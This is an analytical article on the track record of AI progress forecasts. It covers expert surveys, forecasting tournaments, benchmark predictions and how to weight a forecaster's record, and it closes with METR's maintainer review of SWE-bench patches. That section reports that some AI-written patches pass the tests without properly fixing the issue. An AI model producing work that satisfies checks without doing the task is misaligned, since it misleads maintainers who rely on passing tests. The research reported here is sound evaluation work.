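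Alexander called the grading "hard and subjective", and his tables are inconsistent on two milestones. One table dates human-level speech transcription to 2022 and the reconstruction of a 3D scene from video to 2021, both well ahead of the experts' median forecast of 2026. Two later tables in the same article mark both as not yet achieved. If the later tables are right, only four milestones arrived early and six were late, so the experts look slightly too optimistic.

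The grading date also matters, because a count made before all the forecast dates have passed exaggerates how often the experts were too cautious. In 2023, for example, a milestone with a median forecast of 2026 could already count as early but not yet as late.

The forecasts with the most distant dates have been the least accurate. The 2016 respondents gave 2051 for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 2066 for AI proving new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she explained that by the middle of the year she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Even if AI needs several more years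 to do this, the 2066 date will have been decades too late.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and 740 respondents, most of them new. This time, all nine milestones that were reached came earlier than the median date. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming that early.

Some of those milestones had already been met when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, and all three of the survey's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the researchers' median forecast for it was 2027. This error might be excusable, since few people expect a survey about the future to include things that have already happened. The researchers also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but the judges ruled that ChatGPT met them when it came out three months after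 the survey closed.

The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. In both surveys they placed Angry Birds among the first tasks, but AI had still not beaten the best players when Alexander wrote.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible, regardless of when they were asked. If they did only that, every forecast date would have moved later by the six years between the two surveys. If they were forecasting fixed dates and learned nothing new, none would have moved. The median shift was three years. He concludes that the 2016 experts may have been partly lucky, because the numbers of years they habitually gave happened to suit the period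 that followed.

The researchers also gave conflicting answers to differently worded questions. They gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images in a particular way, but they also said 50% when asked how likely this was by 2026. People who had thought the question through would have given a much higher number for the later date.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

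In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened and funded a contest with narrower questions on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and image classifiers' accuracy on images altered to fool them.

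For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest began, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

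The MATH result shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on its deadline. Google's Minerva alone raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and it came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the same forecast would have been slightly too high, and people might now cite it as hype.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could give on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part and later worked on *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

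Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without such limits. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. He doubted that most AI researchers would have done better. In 2021, he had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

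The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, with his reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reported that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th. He judged that the combined forecast on Metaculus had done slightly better than his own. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining two already published methods could have reached 74.2%.

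His reasoning was partly right. He thought improvements in several areas could together add about 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. He named most of the causes, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two correct forecasts are a small sample, so his written reasoning is useful extra evidence that he wasn't just lucky.

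Even with a numerical score, people could disagree about what counted. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's post argued about whether such a result would have counted. One said that the human contestants had no calculators and that a system able to try a thousand candidate answers isn't showing the same skill. Another found no such restriction in the Metaculus question. The two scores differ by almost 15 points, which is more than many of the errors people criticise forecasters for.

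Metaculus's record on AI is good but not exceptional. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 points overall. The smaller margin on AI questions may mean AI is harder to forecast, or just that people wrote harder questions about it.

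### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, who made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

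The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of the four questions about AI performance, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The last row is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

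| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so the real advantage is much smaller.

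Some superforecasters seem to have missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just reached. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. Steinhardt thought that some might have run out of time at first, and that the experts may have done better only because they knew about Minerva.

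Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts were further off on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

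In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it and AI happened to progress quickly. These results can't separate the two explanations.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as those concerning weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. On MATH and the Olympiad, however, "no change" would have been worse than almost any forecast the participants made, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is a good forecast for AI.

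The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating trends. Educated members of the public did much worse than the participants and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

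### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Respondents to AI Digest's survey had very different expectations from the superforecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and about three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half of the 421 expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts are therefore a fair test of how accurately people who expect fast progress predict a single year.

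| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
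| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look very accurate, but both need qualification. Epoch AI notes that the final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and that stronger, untested models might have done better. On FrontierMath, the starting score rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the announcement came while the survey was open, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Some respondents therefore had far less left to predict than others.

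A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and their explanations suggest why some forecasts missed. On Cybench, many assumed the tasks would be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting both what models could do and what companies would report, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish.

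Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies worked hard to improve their scores on this test, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI thinks each of these arguments was broadly right and isn't sure why the score stopped where it did. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many. AI Futures Project also overestimated progress on this benchmark in *AI 2027*, so the error was not unique to this survey.

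The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The survey's outdated starting figure explains some of the gap. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) with total sales in 2025, though of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total. These two problems don't explain the whole gap, because many respondents expected the companies' combined revenue to double or triple in the year, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times.

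Most people seem to have chosen a small round number for public concern, such as 1% or 2%. A few predicted more than 5%, expecting job losses or safety fears to make AI a leading political issue. Concern rose, but by much less than the median forecast implied. Epoch AI suggests that people who work on a technology overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

Respondents also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. This gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question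 could resolve.)

The 30% forecast was the worst of the three. A model met OpenAI's definition of high risk if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that models couldn't do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the second, which in Epoch AI's view GPT-5.2 seems to have been able to do.

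### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Annual surveys are too infrequent to show how forecasters respond to new models, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel in 2025 that makes new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as tracking what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why.

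The panel, LEAP, draws on more kinds of expert than the AI Impacts surveys did. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. A LEAP "expert" may know a lot about labour markets or regulation but have no special knowledge of how well language models write code.

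Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but its experts have already been clearly wrong on one. In a survey between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had soon reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030.

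The question about 2026 must now resolve at 33% or more, because the best score counts even if later models score lower. They might, since LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time and a later set could be harder. Counting the best score favors AI systems, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

The test was also very small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but a more plausible one when the forecasting question counts the best of many attempts by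 many models. The experts were very probably too cautious, but 15 problems are too few to measure by how much.

The institute also found that experts and superforecasters on the panel usually expect similar amounts of progress. Where they differ, the experts tend to expect more, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure.

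LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 include the capacity of the world's largest data centres, the share of technology companies' new hires who have little experience, and the value of AI companies per employee. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey, which also included short-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. These forecasts will test the panel on more than a single coding benchmark.

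AI Digest is running its survey again. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited predictions of benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The questions run to the end of December, so nobody can score the survey before then. Cotra, who finished third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, made a forecast in mid-January 2026 of the year's 50% time horizon on software tasks. By early March she already thought it was clearly too conservative.

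### Which forecasts were too low, and which too high

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd has some stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also reports that his own figures for 2026 were too low.

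He judges company leaders rather kindly, saying that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But a six-month prediction that takes 18 months to come true is a year late. That is a serious error for a business planning next year's hiring, even if the leaders were closer than the superforecasters on the direction and scale of progress.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores most when AI systems were still doing badly. When people made their forecasts, the best score was 6.9% on MATH, 24.5% on OSWorld and 35% on Cybench, and all three rose much more than the median forecaster expected. FrontierMath also started low, but the forecast was about right. The clearest overestimate in AI Digest's survey was for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72% after o3. People may be slow to expect a rapid rise and then expect it to continue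 to the top, but there are too few cases to be confident.

Outside the benchmarks, forecasts erred in both directions. Even people who expected very fast progress greatly underestimated revenue, but they overestimated public concern. Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't underestimating technological progress in general. In the contest where MATH results surprised forecasters, image classifiers' resistance to altered images improved slowly, which suggests that systems can become more capable without becoming more reliable at the same rate.

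There have been fewer independent tests than questions. MATH appears in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and a few language models account for most of the large surprises. Many forecasts also take years to resolve. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. There is good evidence that most groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2025, but much less evidence of how much to correct the next forecast.

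## How much does a good record tell us about the next forecast?

Some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, but it takes many questions to identify them. The Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, identified superforecasters by asking thousands of people more than 100 questions over about nine months and picking the top 2%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend this method to anyone who has the resources for it, because luck matters less over many questions. Of the five kinds of evidence they review about who will forecast well, past accuracy is roughly the strongest and expertise in the subject is roughly the weakest. AI Impacts' *Forecasting methodology* also ranks past performance first, but only performance "in the same broad domain".

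Hardly anyone has a record of that size on AI. The State of AI Report took eight annual rounds to collect 69 graded forecasts, and AI Digest's 2025 survey had only eleven questions. Most claims that somebody "has been right about AI" rest on fewer cases, which are often related.

### When four surprises may be one

The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. On each one, dividing the experts' probability for the actual outcome by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply these:

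2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But if all four outcomes reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, they amount to one observation. A reasonable estimate of its strength is the geometric mean of the four ratios (the fourth root of their product), which is about 2.8. One could also count the three test scores as one surprise and the later Olympiad result as another, which gives about 10.

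| How many separate surprises? | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the experts' view, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 65 | 98% | 96% |
| Two | 10 | 91% | 76% |
| One | 2.8 | 74% | 49% |

Someone who began sceptical of the experts' view would end up almost certain of it in the first case and undecided in the last. The probabilities describe groups whose members disagreed widely, so the ratios don't apply to any particular expert or superforecaster. The example also leaves out the climate questions, on which the experts were further off. It illustrates the method and doesn't establish which group forecasts better.

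Even a weak correlation between results makes a track record much less informative. If every pair of *n* results has a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. For 100 results with a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine independent ones.

### Common faults in track records

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 predictions made between 1950 and 2025, one per person. All 29 missed, because the list includes only failed predictions. The "12 of 29 named forecasters" in its headline are those who made their predictions since 2016, though the phrase is easy to misread as a failure rate. A list that leaves out correct predictions can't show how often AI forecasters fail.

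Lists of successes have the same fault. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes eleven forecasts, one of which is only a partial hit by the report's own grading, but the page also gives the full count, including misses.

Even a full count is hard to interpret without a base rate, meaning how often forecasts of that kind come true. As of July 2026, the State of AI Report had graded 59 forecasts and counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%. Only two of the next ten forecasts were hits, which lowered the rate to 48%. If a well-informed outsider would have given each of the 69 forecasts a 20% chance, we would expect about 14 hits, and the actual 33 would be remarkable. At 50%, we would expect 34 or 35 hits, and the record would show no skill.

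The report argues that most of its forecasts were long shots, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. Many were, but five of the 69 predicted that something would stay the same or fail to happen, for example that challengers would not significantly weaken Nvidia's position. Four of those five came true, and the other partly did. The report did not publish an outsider's probability beside each forecast, so readers can only guess at the base rate. Its website now lets readers vote on open forecasts, which could fill this gap if it keeps a record of votes cast before the outcomes are known.

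The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* also grades the report's own forecasts and gives a reason for every verdict, which makes the generous ones easy to find. One forecast marked as a hit, from 2021, was that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model scored 89.53% against a best of 90.88% and had about a fifth as many parameters, so it missed on both counts. Another forecast marked as a hit was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. According to a note, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the report has a rule against editing forecasts after publication.

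Counting both of these as misses and leaving out the five "nothing changes" forecasts lowers the hit rate only slightly, from 48% to 42%. How partial hits are counted matters more. The latest ten forecasts score 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Vague wording could cause more trouble next year, since one of the nine open forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Whoever grades it will have to decide what AGI means.

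Forecasters can score well by answering easy questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a standard correction, which subtracts the average score of everyone who answered the same question and divides by the spread of those scores. After this correction, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better) on questions where others average 0.03 does worse than one who scores 0.20 where others average 0.30.

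The date of the forecast matters too. Epoch AI found that in AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% below the final score, while the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. Ranking early and late respondents together therefore favors those who answered later.

Picking out winners after the event is harder to correct. If 527 forecasters were no better than a prediction market and someone tested each at the usual 5% level, about 26 would seem to beat the market by luck. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, allowed for this when checking ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none beat it convincingly.

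Fame similarly favors forecasts that turned out to be right. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is well known partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from the same year. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his forecasting because readers were already following him before its predictions came due.

### From next year's scores to distant questions

People often use track records to decide whose forecasts about AGI or human extinction to believe, though nobody can score those forecasts yet. The 2022 tournament offers little support for this. Short-run accuracy had near-zero correlations with views on long-term risks, and none of them were statistically significant.

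The 2025 survey had a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who gave later dates. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. But the survey included few sceptics. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of the second group still expected them within about 15 years.

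Perhaps skill at short-run questions doesn't help much with distant ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores and badly calibrated on AGI. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of practice with AGI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes a similar point about existential risk, where feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

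The resolved questions may also not have tested what people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They crucially disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. When two people give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand such questions would not show which of them is right.

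The choice of questions probably explains much of the survey result, though not all of it. People with earlier dates for human-level AI did tend to predict higher benchmark scores, so the questions separated the groups a little. In the tournament, many of the resolved questions, such as the price of hydrogen, had nothing to do with AI, so they didn't test judgment about whether AI will escape human control. With only 38 questions, luck also makes any real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2. Nobody yet knows how much of the near-zero result comes from the questions and how much from a real lack of transfer.

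Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 are closer to the dispute, such as how many people in developed countries will be in the labour force and what share of the US economy will come from software and information services. But even with a well-chosen question, one outcome can be much stronger evidence than the other. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour, but if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91) in the superforecasters' favour.

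### Private information and motive

Many people who publish AI forecasts have something to gain from a particular answer. AI companies raise money and recruit staff on the promise of fast progress, and companies that sell AI tools want customers to believe the tools already work. Campaigners for regulation get more attention if the danger seems near. Professional critics have a stake too, since readers who came for criticism may leave if they start agreeing with the companies.

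There is direct evidence that this affects the companies' numbers. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed to it did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. That score was about 25%, while the best result in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was about 18.7%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI did anything wrong, because two organisations can test a model under different conditions. But a forecaster who relied on OpenAI's figure was starting about a third too high. On LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the model it released.

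A forecaster's motive does not reveal which way they will err, though. The State of AI Report calls its worst recent miss a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when it actually rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The report was too pessimistic even though its author is a prominent voice in AI investment and might be expected to be too optimistic about it.

People with a stake in a question may still be right about it. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, has an obvious interest in whether AI will overtake superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to claims that they were "bullish" about this happening. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also points out that few of the test's questions have resolved, and that most of those had short deadlines. Anyone can check that against the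 list of questions, so the company's motive hardly matters, though it would matter much more if readers had to take the claim on trust.

Forecasts from company leaders are the hardest to weigh. Leaders have the strongest motives to exaggerate, but they also have the best information because they see models months before anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company claims its next model will automate most programming. If it would make this claim 80% of the time when its internal tests supported it and 50% of the time when they did not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. Now suppose the company would warn customers about an unreliable model 30% of the time, but would give the same warning about a reliable model only 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio for that warning is 10. This is why OpenAI's admission in 2023 that GPT-4 invented facts was better evidence than its praise for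 the model.

Inside information is also less useful for forecasts further into the future. A chief executive may know what the next model can do, but the models of 2032 don't exist yet. And some company forecasts are partly plans. When Dario Amodei predicts how much of Anthropic's code AI will write, he can help make the prediction come true by telling his engineers to use AI. If it does come true, that would be weaker evidence about what will happen at other companies.

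### Giving a source more or less weight

Somebody who wants to use a record can go through these steps:

1. Describe the new question by subject, horizon and type, such as "coding, one year, benchmark score" or "employment, ten years, effect on the economy".
2. Collect all of the source's past forecasts that match, whether or not anyone remembers them. Leave out the one that made the source famous, since it is the reason for looking.
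3. Compare them with what other people, or a simple rule, predicted for the same questions at about the same time.
4. Put forecasts that a single event could have decided into one group, and count each group once.
5. Start by trusting all sources equally, and move away from that only as far as the number of groups justifies.

For the last step, one simple rule is to multiply a source's measured advantage by *n* / (*n* + 20), where *n* is the number of groups. If a source's errors have been 30% smaller than other people's over five groups, the adjusted advantage is 6%. Over 80 groups, it would be 24%. The 20 is a matter of judgement, and a more sceptical reader would use a larger number.

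The weight given to a track record should depend on the subject, even when the forecasters are the same. In the 2025 survey, respondents could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on each of the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on AI companies' revenue. The State of AI Report does better on what companies will build and sell, where it scored 75% with half credit for partial hits, than on geopolitics or investment, where it scored 38%. But it made only four forecasts in each of those two subjects, so turning one miss into a hit would have raised that subject's score by 25 points.

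A forecast's time horizon and the type of question can matter as much as its subject. An AI company chief executive's forecast of how a model due next month will score on a test deserves a lot of weight if outsiders will run the test. His forecast of whether other companies will find the model useful within a year deserves less, because he knows his own product better than he knows their work. His early access to models is little help in forecasting how many jobs AI will replace by 2035, and his commercial interest is as strong as ever, so that forecast should get no more weight than his published reasons support.

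## What do coding benchmarks show about useful work?

Coding benchmarks show that AI models have become much better at solving programming problems, but a high score overstates how much of their code the maintainers of a working project would accept. A benchmark's tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases the test's author thought of. Maintainers also have to understand the code, keep it working for years and make sure it doesn't break something else.

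### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, somebody reported an issue, such as a bug, and a developer fixed it with a pull request that the project accepted. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

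Two sets of tests then determine whether the patch succeeds. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model isn't given the tests, and its patch must pass all of them to get credit. Nobody reads the code, so a patch could get full credit even if it copied fifty lines from another file instead of calling an existing function that does the same thing.

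Some of the original SWE-bench problems had unclear descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems, with three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

### Would the projects accept the code?

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The agents used five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for reviewers' inconsistency, METR found that the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

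METR mixed 47 patches by human developers, which the projects had accepted years before, in with the models' patches. The maintainers did not know which were which and would have merged only 68% of the human ones, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

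Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but on average they rated them 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. METR also tried an easier standard that counted any patch rated more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated test scores.

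METR's baseline affects every result, but it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. Sampling error alone means the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Based on METR's averages, the gap would be about 16 points with a 55% baseline and about 30 with an 81% baseline. The gap's existence is therefore more certain than its size. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that reviewer's strictness rather than the project's standards.

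The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the code was poor (too long, for example, or not in the project's style), it broke something else, or it didn't properly fix the issue. A developer can often fix poor style in a few minutes. But a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is worse than no patch, because somebody may believe it works.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many that now passed were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models.

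METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers who reviewed the patches also couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks. METR did favor the agents in one respect by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require.

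The results are also out of date as a measure of what the best models can do, as Joel Becker, one of the researchers, acknowledged, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He expects even a tenfold gap to close fast if capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, closing the gap would take 10 to 20 months.

But Becker's argument depends on maintainers' acceptance rate rising as fast as test scores, and the study couldn't establish that it does. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

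### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified also has faults as a test of whether code works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

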